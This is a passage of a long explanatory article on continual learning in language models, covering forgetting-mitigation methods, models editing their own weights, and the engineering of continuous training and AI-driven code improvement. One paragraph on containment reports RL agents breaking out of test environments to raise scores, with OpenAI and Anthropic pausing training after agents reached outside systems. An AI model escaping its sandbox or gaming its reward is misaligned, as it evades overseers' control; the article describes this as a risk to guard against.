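w* holds the weights after task A, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the answers on A depend on weight i. In the two-weight model, Fᵢ is the square of the input that weight i multiplies, so task A gives F = (1, 0). The penalty pulls the first weight back to 1 and leaves the second free, so training on B ends at (1, −1).

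The method does worse when a task depends on a combination of weights. Suppose the model has solved task A, with input (1, 1) and answer 1, using weights (0.5, 0.5), and task B has input (1, 0) and answer 1. Weights of (1, 0) would solve both. But F is now (1, 1), so the penalty applies to any change in either weight, even when the changes cancel out on A. With λ = 1, training ends at (0.75, 0.5), and the model answers 1.25 on A and 0.75 on B. The program also has to store an old value and an importance for every weight, which triples the memory the weights take up.

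Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. If a layer's weights form a table W with d rows and d columns, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and d columns. For d = 4,096 and r = 16, the add-on contains 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Removing the add-on restores the original model, but while it is in place it affects every token the model processes, so it can still interfere with old abilities. Lin and colleagues cite research in which LoRA forgot less than full finetuning but also learned less. The publication Transformer compares the add-ons to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but would never turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

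A separate add-on for each task would avoid the interference, but the software would then have to select which one to load, as it does with Cheng and colleagues' written instructions.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues reasoned that a single fact should need very few weights, whereas an ordinary feedforward layer uses every weight to process every token. In a model of 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one such layer with a memory layer of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are weights, so they remain after the conversation ends. For each token, the layer finds the 32 best-matching keys in each of four heads and combines their values.

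Training every slot that a new fact touches still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some slots do general work such as helping with grammar. Sparse memory finetuning therefore gives each slot a score, which Lin and colleagues borrowed from document search:

score(i) = (uses of slot i ÷ uses of all slots) × ln((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

The first factor counts uses of slot i in the current batch of training text. In the second, N is the number of batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is how many of those batches use slot i. A slot that accounts for 2% of the uses in the current batch but is used in 990 of the 1,000 ordinary batches scores about 0.0002. A slot that accounts for only 0.5% of the uses but is used in just 2 ordinary batches scores about 0.029, roughly 145 times higher. The program changes the values in the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

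In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with up to 500 slots changing at each step. Lin and colleagues then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of general questions that the training did not cover. The score fell by 89% after full finetuning and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. The sparse method also forgot less when the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia. Part of its advantage came from a simpler optimiser, which didn't help the other two methods in the same way. However, the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same optimiser.

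The experiment doesn't show how much the memory can hold. If no two facts shared a slot, 1,000 facts with 500 slots each would use half of the million slots. Facts probably share many slots, but a million facts would have to share far more, and the interference could return. Facts are also an easy case for this method because they can be stored in a few places, whereas a skill such as debugging may depend on weights throughout the network.

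A developer would also want to add such a memory to an existing model. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, using an open model of half a billion weights. They replaced three feedforward layers with memory layers, then trained the new layers on general instructions to repair the damage this caused. The model learned new facts with little forgetting, while full finetuning made it worse at school mathematics.

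They also tried a new score, based on how surprising a slot's use is compared with ordinary text. The original score protected old knowledge better when the model learned from one set of questions, but the new score did better on another. The two formulas are similar, and the new one differs mainly in giving extra weight to slots that the current batch uses heavily. It is still unclear which slots a model should change, and both experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones.

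### How far the outputs move

A developer can also limit how much the model's behaviour changes, rather than which weights change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting to how far training moves a model's outputs on the new task from the original model's. This may explain why reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token.

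Suppose a question has two correct wordings. The model gives the first with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. If the training example happens to use the second wording, supervised fine-tuning pushes the probabilities towards 0, 1 and 0. Reinforcement learning rewards either wording, so it can remove the wrong answer and leave the balance between the others alone, at about 0.86, 0.14 and 0. A common measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

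KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

It is 2.30 for the first change and 0.36 for the second. Both models now always answer correctly, but supervised fine-tuning moved its model more than six times as far.

Self-distillation tries to learn from a given answer without forcing its exact wording on the model. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the question x and writes an answer y. Another copy, the teacher, also has a demonstration c in its context. Training moves the student's probabilities p towards the teacher's at every token t of the student's own answer:

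loss = Σₜ KL( p(next token | x, y so far) ‖ p(next token | x, c, y so far) )

In this way, a model that follows a house style when the style guide is in its context could learn to follow the style without the guide.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theory of why self-distillation might protect old abilities. They treat reasoning as a walk through a graph, with easy steps inside clusters of similar ideas and a few difficult steps between clusters. The teacher's hint covers only the difficult steps, so self-distillation changes the model's choices only there. Supervised fine-tuning also changes the easy steps along each example path and can overwrite what earlier tasks need there. They prove that under their assumptions self-distillation can learn new tasks without forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning can cause forgetting. However, they assume that tasks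 conflict only at the easy steps, which the hints never cover, so much of the conclusion follows from how they set up the problem. They also assume that the model already handles the easy steps well. If it makes mistakes there, they can persist because the hint doesn't correct them.

*OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of teacher on five open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. Each model trained on 50,000 mathematics problems and then took five mathematics tests and seven tests of other abilities. The table below shows how average accuracy changed for Qwen3-8B, the largest model. The last column shows how far the model's predictions on the other subjects moved, in hundredths of a nat, using a symmetric measure of the difference between the old and new models.

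| Training | Mathematics (points) | Other subjects (points) | Shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +16.0 | −2.8 | 2.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | +14.1 | +0.8 | 0.23 |
| Teacher: a copy trained by reinforcement learning | +14.2 | +0.8 | 0.28 |
| Teacher: a copy trained by supervised fine-tuning | +13.0 | −4.1 | 2.57 |
| Teacher: a 14-billion-weight pretrained model | +0.2 | −1.1 | 0.55 |
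| Teacher: the same model, shown the solution | −3.0 | −0.1 | 0.27 |

In all four distillation runs the student learned from its own answers, so using a model's own output doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. The student's behaviour largely comes to resemble its teacher's, and even a stronger teacher can lower the student's scores. When the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 learned from the pretrained Qwen3-8B, which was better at mathematics, its mathematics score fell from 26.1% to 24.2% and its score on other subjects fell from 49.8% to 47.1%.

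Xu and colleagues found that forgetting correlates more consistently with the shift in a model's predictions on other subjects than with the shift on the training task, which is the quantity used in *RL's Razor*. This is partly expected, because they measured the shift on other subjects with the same tests they used to measure forgetting, and a model whose predictions on those tests have not changed cannot have got worse at them. The shift on the training task would be a more useful warning if it were as reliable, because an engineer can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

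### The limits of self-distillation

In the last row of the table, the model trained by plain self-distillation kept its old abilities but learned no mathematics. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from training Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to call software tools. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's tool-calling accuracy from 52.6% to 66.0% and lowered its average on five general tests from 66.0% to 64.0%. Self-distillation left the general average unchanged but lowered tool-calling accuracy to 35.1%. A smaller Qwen model learned the task by self-distillation, though less well than by supervised fine-tuning, and it forgot less.

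Zhu and colleagues think the difficulty is that the student's attempts at unfamiliar material are often wrong, and the teacher's probabilities for continuing a wrong answer are unreliable. They instead apply the teacher's probabilities to the text of the given answer. With Llama, this method scored 67.0% on the new task and 64.8% on the general tests. It learned slightly more than supervised fine-tuning and forgot slightly less.

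Models trained by self-distillation can also learn quickly and then lose what they learned. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. They compared GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives one score to a whole answer, with SDPO, a form of self-distillation whose teacher sees feedback on earlier attempts. After the mathematics stage, scores on a competition test had risen from 32.7% to 56.4% with SDPO and to 44.7% with GRPO. By the end of the coding stage, the SDPO model had fallen back to 34.4% on that test and scored 9.9% on tool use, down from 48.9% before training. The GRPO model finished above the original model in every category.

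SDPO sets a target for every token, so training reinforces the teacher's quirks of format and phrasing as much as its useful advice. The effect is worse when the teacher is updated to follow the student, because the student copies the quirks and the teacher then picks them up again. In one version the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after each step, and the model collapsed after the third subject. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone, they repaired much of the damage by refreshing the teacher only every ten steps, which raised the average over five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%.

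SDPO often improved scores on tests that were very similar to the new subject or very different from it, and the largest losses came in between. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, training with a frozen teacher in any of the four subjects lowered the score from 62.9% to between 58.7% and 61.6%, while GRPO never lowered it by more than 0.7 points. The two-weight model also predicts the greatest harm in between, at 45°, and Wang and colleagues note that the pattern agrees with earlier theory about linear models. A developer who checks an update only on unrelated tests may therefore miss the abilities it damages most.

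### Weights that change while the model reads

The methods so far change a model's weights between periods of use. Test-time training changes some of them while the model reads. In its simplest form it changes how linear attention fills its fixed-size table S. It treats the table as a tiny network that should return the value v when it receives the key k, and takes one step of gradient descent for each token:

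S ← S + η k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

The expression v − Sᵀk is the difference between the right value and the one the table already returns. If the two match, nothing changes, so the model writes only what the table lacks. Layers of this type, with an added setting that makes old content fade, now make up much of Qwen3.5, a family of open models that includes one with 27 billion weights.

The update rule is still gradient descent, so it still causes forgetting. If the table first stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 0 under the key (1, 1), it ends at (0.5, −0.5), as in the example that opened this section. The software also normally clears the table when a conversation ends, so this kind of learning helps within a long text but does not by itself carry anything into the next conversation.

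Google has tried to combine such fast learning with slower kinds. Its Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen model, and the small network changes its weights when the text contains something surprising. Nested Learning, from November 2025, divides a network into parts that update at different rates. In IBM's description, the fast parts handle the immediate context, slower parts capture more stable patterns, and deep layers remain mostly fixed. One part might change with every sentence and another once a day, so a detail would have to recur many times before it affected the slowest weights.

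Google built a prototype, Hope, on this principle. It predicted text more accurately than a standard Transformer and found single facts in long documents more reliably than an earlier test-time training model and Mamba 2, another design with a fixed-size memory. Researchers usually measure forgetting by training a model on one subject after another and then retesting it on the first, which these tests did not do. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said the results do not resolve the problem of forgetting. He also pointed out that companies trust models partly because their weights stay the same, whereas a model that keeps learning could behave differently for each user.

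### The dispute over difficulty

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that researchers would not solve within the next few years. According to the publication Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that it needed solving, because he expected larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from a system that learns as people do.

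Lampinen argues that the field long studied the wrong problem, because researchers tested small, often untrained networks on long series of tasks. Larger models forget less, as do pretrained ones, and the benefit of pretraining grows with size. One reason is that the gradients of different tasks overlap less in a wider network. The two-weight model suggests why this helps. Learning one task barely affects another when their directions are nearly at right angles, and two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of a right angle. He makes a similar argument about loss of plasticity, the declining ability to learn new things. Developers already put models through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one.

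That argument shows that developers can control forgetting when they choose the data for each stage and test the results before release. A model that learned from whatever its users gave it would have neither protection. The effect of model size is also less clear than Lampinen suggests. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning lowered the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5's score on other subjects by only 1.0 point and the 7-billion-weight version's by 4.5 points. But the smaller model had not learned any mathematics, and it had less knowledge to lose. The 4-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3 lost similar amounts.

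Lampinen sees transfer as the main remaining weakness. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may also come to understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they learn new fields less efficiently than that experience would suggest. A method could score perfectly on every test of forgetting without improving transfer, because those tests only measure whether a model keeps its old abilities. Transfer matters more than avoiding forgetting for recursive self-improvement, since each lesson has to make the next one easier. Lampinen thinks notes, retrieval and occasional retraining might be enough if combined well, but he allows that something more fundamental may have to change.

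Research published in 2026 does not confirm Douglas's forecast. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still described learning after training as something Google was exploring, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Later papers explained more about when models forget, but most of their experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. *Denser ≠ Better* also weakened the case for one of the most promising methods. Companies may have made progress they have not published.

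Some researchers are now letting models decide how to change weights. SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a model write its own training examples and choose the settings for retraining. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that repeated updates made the model considerably worse at earlier tasks. In November 2026 another MIT group described how GPT-6 Astra, a leading model from OpenAI, had edited a much smaller model directly. Changing 0.016% of the smaller model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The smaller model had a known fault, and Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on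 earlier experiments by people.

Later that month, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that Qwen3.5-27B could edit its own weights. In each session the model received its weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a programming workspace that blocked gradients and optimisers. It could run itself up to 20 times to compare versions. In the main series of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The other two gained 4.0 points and a statistically insignificant 0.5. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Of the three smaller models in the family, one made no edit and the other two wrecked their own performance. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

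The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers then ran past the length limit. It probably taught the model no new mathematics. The setting helps control how fast the table in each layer fades. Raising it makes older content fade sooner, which may have helped the model stop repeating itself. Fan and colleagues show one answer in which the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times. Because the edit changes every linear-attention layer, it affects how the model processes everything it reads, and better mathematics scores don't rule out losses on other tasks.

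## Running training that never stops: the systems engineering

In a conventional training run, engineers reserve a cluster of chips for weeks or months, train the model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Faults during the run don't affect customers, who are still using the previous model. A service that learns while people use it never stops training, so it has to train and serve at the same time, load new weights onto machines that are answering requests, and test each update before the next one is due. The measurements below come from conventional runs. A continuously trained service would face the same faults as well as these extra demands.

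### Failures and checkpoints

Large models train on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. In the usual synchronous design, every GPU computes gradients for its share of the work, and the GPUs then combine them. None can start the next step until the combined gradients are ready, so one failed GPU stops all the others.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta confirmed or suspected a hardware fault in about 78% of them. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every half hour. But rates per chip differ widely between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another figure from Meta, 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which is about six times as many failures per chip as in the Llama 3 run.

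To limit the work lost in a failure, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which holds the weights, the optimiser's records and the position in the data. At about 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up 5.7 TB. After a failure, software or an engineer has to find the faulty machine, replace it, reconnect the GPUs, load the checkpoint and repeat the lost work.

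Saving often takes time, while saving rarely means repeating more work. Suppose each save stops training for c minutes, the program saves every τ minutes, and failures come M minutes apart. The share of time lost is then about

c/τ + τ/(2M)

The second term has a 2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when τ = √(2cM). If a save takes 30 seconds and failures come every three hours, the program should save about every 13 minutes and will lose about 7.5% of its time. With a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval is about 4 minutes and the loss is 24%. Cutting each save to one second would reduce the loss to about 4%, not counting the restart.

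*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. It keeps backup copies on other machines in the cluster, so a restart doesn't have to wait for distant storage. Other designs speed up the restart. *PHOENIX* (2026) swaps in a replacement machine without restarting the whole job, which took about 30 seconds in a test on 64 servers. A conventional restart took 150 seconds, and the job then had to repeat all the work since the last checkpoint, which was 82 minutes in one simulated failure.

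The usual summary of all this is the effective training time ratio, which *LayerCheck* (2026) defines as

ETTR = training time / (training time + checkpoint time + recovery time)

ByteDance kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful training for up to 97% of the time. That is harder with around 100,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a 2026 paper by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Meta, estimates a failure every 18 minutes at that size. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 8 minutes in every 18 for useful training. Part of the restart is spent reconnecting the GPUs, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

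They divide the cluster into 12 replicas, each with 8,192 GPUs and a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the other 11 carry on. The returning replica copies the latest weights from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed. If, over 18 minutes, everything stalls for 3 minutes, 11 replicas run for 7 and all 12 run for the other 8, the useful share of computing time is (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%.

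| Job | GPUs | Useful time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% | measured |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | up to 97% | measured |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 95–97% | measured |
| Meta, full restarts | about 100,000 | 44% | calculated |
| Meta, one replica restarts | about 100,000 | 80% | calculated |

The last two figures are less certain than the others. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate would mean a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, and the useful share would be 80% with full restarts and 93% with partial ones. The 3-minute stall is also partly a forecast. In the single short test at full size, the stalls added up to nearly 5 minutes, which would give a useful share of about 72%. Salpekar and colleagues got 3 minutes by subtracting the effect of two faults they had since learned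 to fix.

Smaller teams do not necessarily have an easier time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined a run on 504 GPUs in which automatic restarts resumed training in only 4 of 12 cases, though this was 2.7 times the success rate of manual recovery. A storage bottleneck that had not shown up in tests on two to four servers appeared at about 60. Problems that appear only at scale seriously complicate self-improvement, because a system that redesigns its own training software cannot fully test a change without occupying most of the cluster. Meta gets around part of the problem by imitating a large run on ordinary processors. This revealed that one coordination step would take 9 seconds with 100,000 GPUs, and engineers cut it to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready.

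A chip that stops is easier to deal with than one that silently returns wrong numbers. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that such silent errors occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical faults on seven machines caused 37 interruptions, and finding each cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Smaller errors could go unnoticed for much longer. A service that never stops would build later updates on the damaged weights, and its recent checkpoints would contain the damage too.

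People also interrupt training on purpose. Restarts to change code or data made up 17% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months. If a job crashes just after such a change, engineers can't easily tell whether the new code or a faulty chip caused it. ByteDance's software can revert to the previous code to check, and it delays less urgent changes until a hardware failure forces a restart. A system that kept rewriting its own training code would run into this ambiguity more often.

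### Generating attempts while training

Reinforcement learning (RL) adds a second job for the chips, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. In synchronous RL, the GPUs generate a batch of attempts and then switch to training. Some attempts are many times longer than others, and most of the hardware has little to do while the last few finish. Asynchronous RL runs both jobs at once. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, organise it as follows:

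1. One group of GPUs, the generators, writes attempts continuously. When an attempt ends, a new one takes its place.
2. A scoring program grades each finished attempt, which then waits in a queue.
3. A second group, the trainers, takes a batch from the queue and updates the weights.
4. The generators pause briefly to load the new weights, then continue their half-written attempts.

One attempt can therefore contain text from several versions of the model, and its early parts may be out of date, or stale, by the time the trainers use it. If the longest attempt takes t_gen and one update takes t_train, the greatest lag is t_gen/t_train, rounded up to a whole number of updates. With five-minute attempts and an update every 40 seconds, the oldest text is eight versions behind. Adding more trainers shortens the time per update and so increases the lag. Piché and colleagues express the trade-off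 as

learning speed = reward gained per attempt × attempts per second

Asynchronous training raises the second factor but can lower the first.

On 128 GPUs, PipelineRL trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems about twice as fast as conventional RL. The ratio is approximate because Piché and colleagues partly estimated the conventional system's speed from measurements on fewer GPUs. *AReaL* (Fu et al., 2025) reports a speed-up of up to 2.77 times over synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs. *RollArt* (2025), built for agents that carry out tasks in several steps, processed 2.65 to 4.58 times as much data per second as a basic synchronous system, though this range measures only attempts per second. When RollArt allowed a lag of two versions instead of one, the model learned faster at first and slightly more slowly later.

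How much staleness a model can tolerate seems to depend on the system. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got the best results by letting the trainers run up to eight steps ahead of the generators. In the conventional runs of Piché and colleagues, training still worked with 32 updates from one round of attempts but diverged with 64. *GAC* (2026) warns that gradients from stale attempts can make training unstable.

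In *DORA* (2026), stale attempts were correct as often as fresh ones on problems of similar difficulty, so an update in the middle of an attempt did little harm to the answer. Across all problems, attempts that were one version old were correct 55.6% of the time and fresh ones 58.9%, because hard problems need longer attempts, and a long attempt is more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. Old answers are probably as useful for training as fresh ones only while the lag is small.

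Engineers can limit the lag in several places. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time an attempt spends being written from the time it spends in the queue, and discards surplus attempts from the queue. *KnitTrans* (2026) found that using separate groups of GPUs for generating and training added about one version of lag, compared with one group that alternates between the two. The developers of Solar Open 2 still chose separate groups when they used asynchronous RL to train a model for release. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), their system checks what fraction of each attempt is fresh and removes attempts that failed because the task's software broke down, so that the model is not penalised for failures it did not cause.

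### Two programs that disagree about one model

Even a fresh attempt can be slightly wrong for training. The generators run software optimised for writing text quickly, while the trainers run different software that also computes gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the two programs give the same token different probabilities even though they load the same weights.

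The cause is rounding. Most training uses a number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program has to add 1, 0.003 and 0.003. If it starts with 1 + 0.003, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens with the second 0.003. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding 1 gives 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. Programs that split the work differently add numbers in different orders and so get different answers. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) notes that two programs can both store their results in BF16 and still disagree, because one rounds between two operations and the other rounds only at the end.

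The differences are tiny for one token but build up over a long answer. If the natural logarithms of the two probabilities typically differ by 0.01 per token, in random directions, then the logarithms for a whole answer of 10,000 tokens differ by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. This means one program gives the answer a probability about 2.7 times as high as the other does. The RL update is calculated as if the attempts came from the model in training, so it pushes the weights in a slightly wrong direction, and training can become unstable or collapse.

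One remedy is to multiply each token's contribution by a correction:

correction = min(probability in training / probability in generation, C)

The cap C prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating the update, but it introduces a small bias. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that common versions of this correction add about 25% to the cost of training and leave the finished model tuned to the training software, although customers will use it with the inference software. They instead switched both programs to FP16, an older 16-bit format whose steps near 1 are eight times finer than BF16's. In FP16, both orders of addition in the example above give the same result. The switch nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable with several algorithms and models. Most developers had moved to BF16 because FP16 cannot represent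 numbers above about 66,000 and turns very small gradients into zero unless the program scales them up first.

Khatri and colleagues made a smaller change, using 32-bit numbers only in the model's last layer, and the estimated ceiling on its success rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. However, Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same change failed to prevent collapse. In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab showed how to make the generating software return exactly the same result every time, regardless of which other requests it is handling. This slows generation, and the repeatable results can still differ from those of the training software. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists further remedies, including software that makes the two programs match bit for bit. The cause of the mismatch is now clear, but researchers were still proposing new fixes in October 2026.

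### Moving the numbers

Memory speed often limits chips more than arithmetic speed does. To write one token, a GPU has to read every weight the model uses from memory. The 70-billion-weight model from the section on notes and contexts takes up 140 GB. Eight H100 GPUs, each reading about 3.35 TB per second, need about 5 milliseconds to read it all, so a single user can get at most about 190 tokens per second. But the same pass over the weights can produce a token for each of 64 users in little more time. Serving software therefore batches requests, and a long-running service could hardly be affordable without batching.

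Chips also have to exchange data during training. Engineers put the parts of a large model that exchange data most often in the same server, while replicas, which mainly exchange gradients, can be further apart. In Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. Partly because they had to wait for data, the GPUs in the Llama 3 run achieved only 38–43% of their peak arithmetic speed, not counting the time lost to failures.

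Between distant sites the limit is much tighter. Sending 140 GB of gradients over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 11 seconds, and synchronous training has to do this at every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site k start from shared weights w and train alone for perhaps 500 steps, ending at wₖ. The sites then average their changes and apply the result:

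new w = w − outer step( average over sites of (w − wₖ) )

The outer step is an optimiser that keeps a memory of earlier rounds. Communication falls by a factor of 500, to about 0.02 seconds per step in this example. In the first tests, eight sites working this way did as well as synchronous training, though the models had fewer than half a billion weights. The sites' models drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them makes less sense the further they drift. RL generators avoid this problem because they compute no gradients. They only receive new weights and send back text, so a company could place them far from the trainers.

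### What learning from each user would cost

A service could learn from its users in two ways. It could pool everyone's experience in one shared model, which keeps serving efficient but mixes private information and conflicting preferences. Or it could give each user a separate model, but then it could no longer batch different users' requests through the same weights. For 64 users, the eight GPUs would have to store 64 sets of weights, about 9 TB, far more than their memory holds. Even if the weights fit, reading them all would take a third of a second for each token, so each user would get 3 tokens per second instead of 190.

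Small LoRA add-ons recover most of this loss. An add-on with 200 million numbers takes up 0.4 GB, so 64 of them add about 26 GB to the shared 140 GB. One pass then takes about 6 milliseconds instead of 5. The saving depends on keeping the add-ons small, which also limits how much each can learn. What one user's add-on learns does not help other users. When the company replaces the shared model, it has to retrain the add-ons or throw them away. It also has to check that none of the add-ons, possibly millions of them, has damaged anything.

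### Testing, undoing and containing updates

Any update can damage old abilities, so engineers have to run regression tests, which repeat old tasks to see whether performance has dropped. Detecting a small drop takes many questions. Suppose a model scores 80% and an engineer wants to detect a drop of one percentage point, using twice the standard error of the difference as the threshold. If the old and new versions each answer their own random set of questions, each set needs about 12,800. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number, but the engineer still has to repeat the test for every ability that matters.

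Comparing each version only with the one before it is also risky. If every daily update lowers the model's score by a tenth of a point, no single test will show the drop, but the model will have lost ten points after 100 days. Engineers need a fixed older version for comparison and some tests that never enter the training data. Even then, some problems appear only in real use, so a cautious company first sends a small share of requests to the new version.

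Restoring old weights is easy if the company has kept them, but undoing the faulty version's other effects is harder. That version may already have written notes, filled the RL queue with attempts or produced training examples for its successor. Engineers need to label each of these with the version that made it, so that they can remove it along with the weights. Rolling back also discards whatever the model had learned since the last good version, unless the company can train on the sound part of that experience again.

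Containment has to work during training as well as after release. RL agents run programs and use tools, and if an agent can improve its score by reaching a system outside its test environment, repeated training may make it more likely to do so. Engineers therefore need limits that hold even when an agent tries many ways around them, along with monitoring and a quick way to stop the run. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training after agents reached outside systems. Calculations of useful running time should count such pauses as lost time. Two weeks without training is about 4% of a year, roughly the share of time that Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost to all its interruptions.

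## AI systems that improve their own code and training

Most of the machinery in a training run is software, as is the harness around a model, so an AI system that can program can try to improve both. Improving the harness makes an agent more capable without changing the model. Faster training software makes the next model cheaper or quicker to produce. A system could also work on research questions, such as which training method to try or how to interpret a surprising result.

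These kinds of work differ in how quickly anyone can tell whether a change helped. A timer shows within minutes whether a piece of training code runs faster, and a few dozen tasks give a rough idea of whether a new harness is better. A new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, so a fair test can take as much compute as a large training run.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs by a process that imitates natural selection. The user describes the goal in ordinary language and supplies a starting program, typically a simple and slow one. The user also writes an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and scores it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the loop that follows:

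1. The system picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator compiles the new program, runs it and scores it.
4. Correct programs with high scores enter the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

DeepMind uses two models for the second step. Gemini Flash is fast and supplies many ideas, while the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones.

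AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population of programs, because if its database kept only the best one, every new candidate would be a variation on it and the search would get stuck once no small change helped. One technique divides the programs into "islands", separate groups that evolve side by side and only occasionally exchange members. Another, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind. A short program can then survive even if a longer one is faster, and an idea in it may prove useful many rounds later. AlphaEvolve went through 15 rounds of changes to build a program that found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method for this case, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49.

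Building on earlier attempts seems to work better than making many separate ones. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) compared an evolutionary search of 40 proposals with the best of 40 separate attempts by each of three models. The task was to speed up five small GPU operations. The search produced the fastest code for four of them, with speed-ups of 2.2 to 12.5 times. On the fifth, its code was slower than the original, while one model's best separate attempt was 1.83 times as fast as the original. Some of the search's advantage may come from the choice of models.

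### Why a 23% gain became 1%

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel used to train Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, and this one multiplies large matrices. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the kernel became 23% faster and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

The difference follows from Amdahl's law. If a part of a job takes up a share f of the original time, and that part becomes s times as fast, then

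overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

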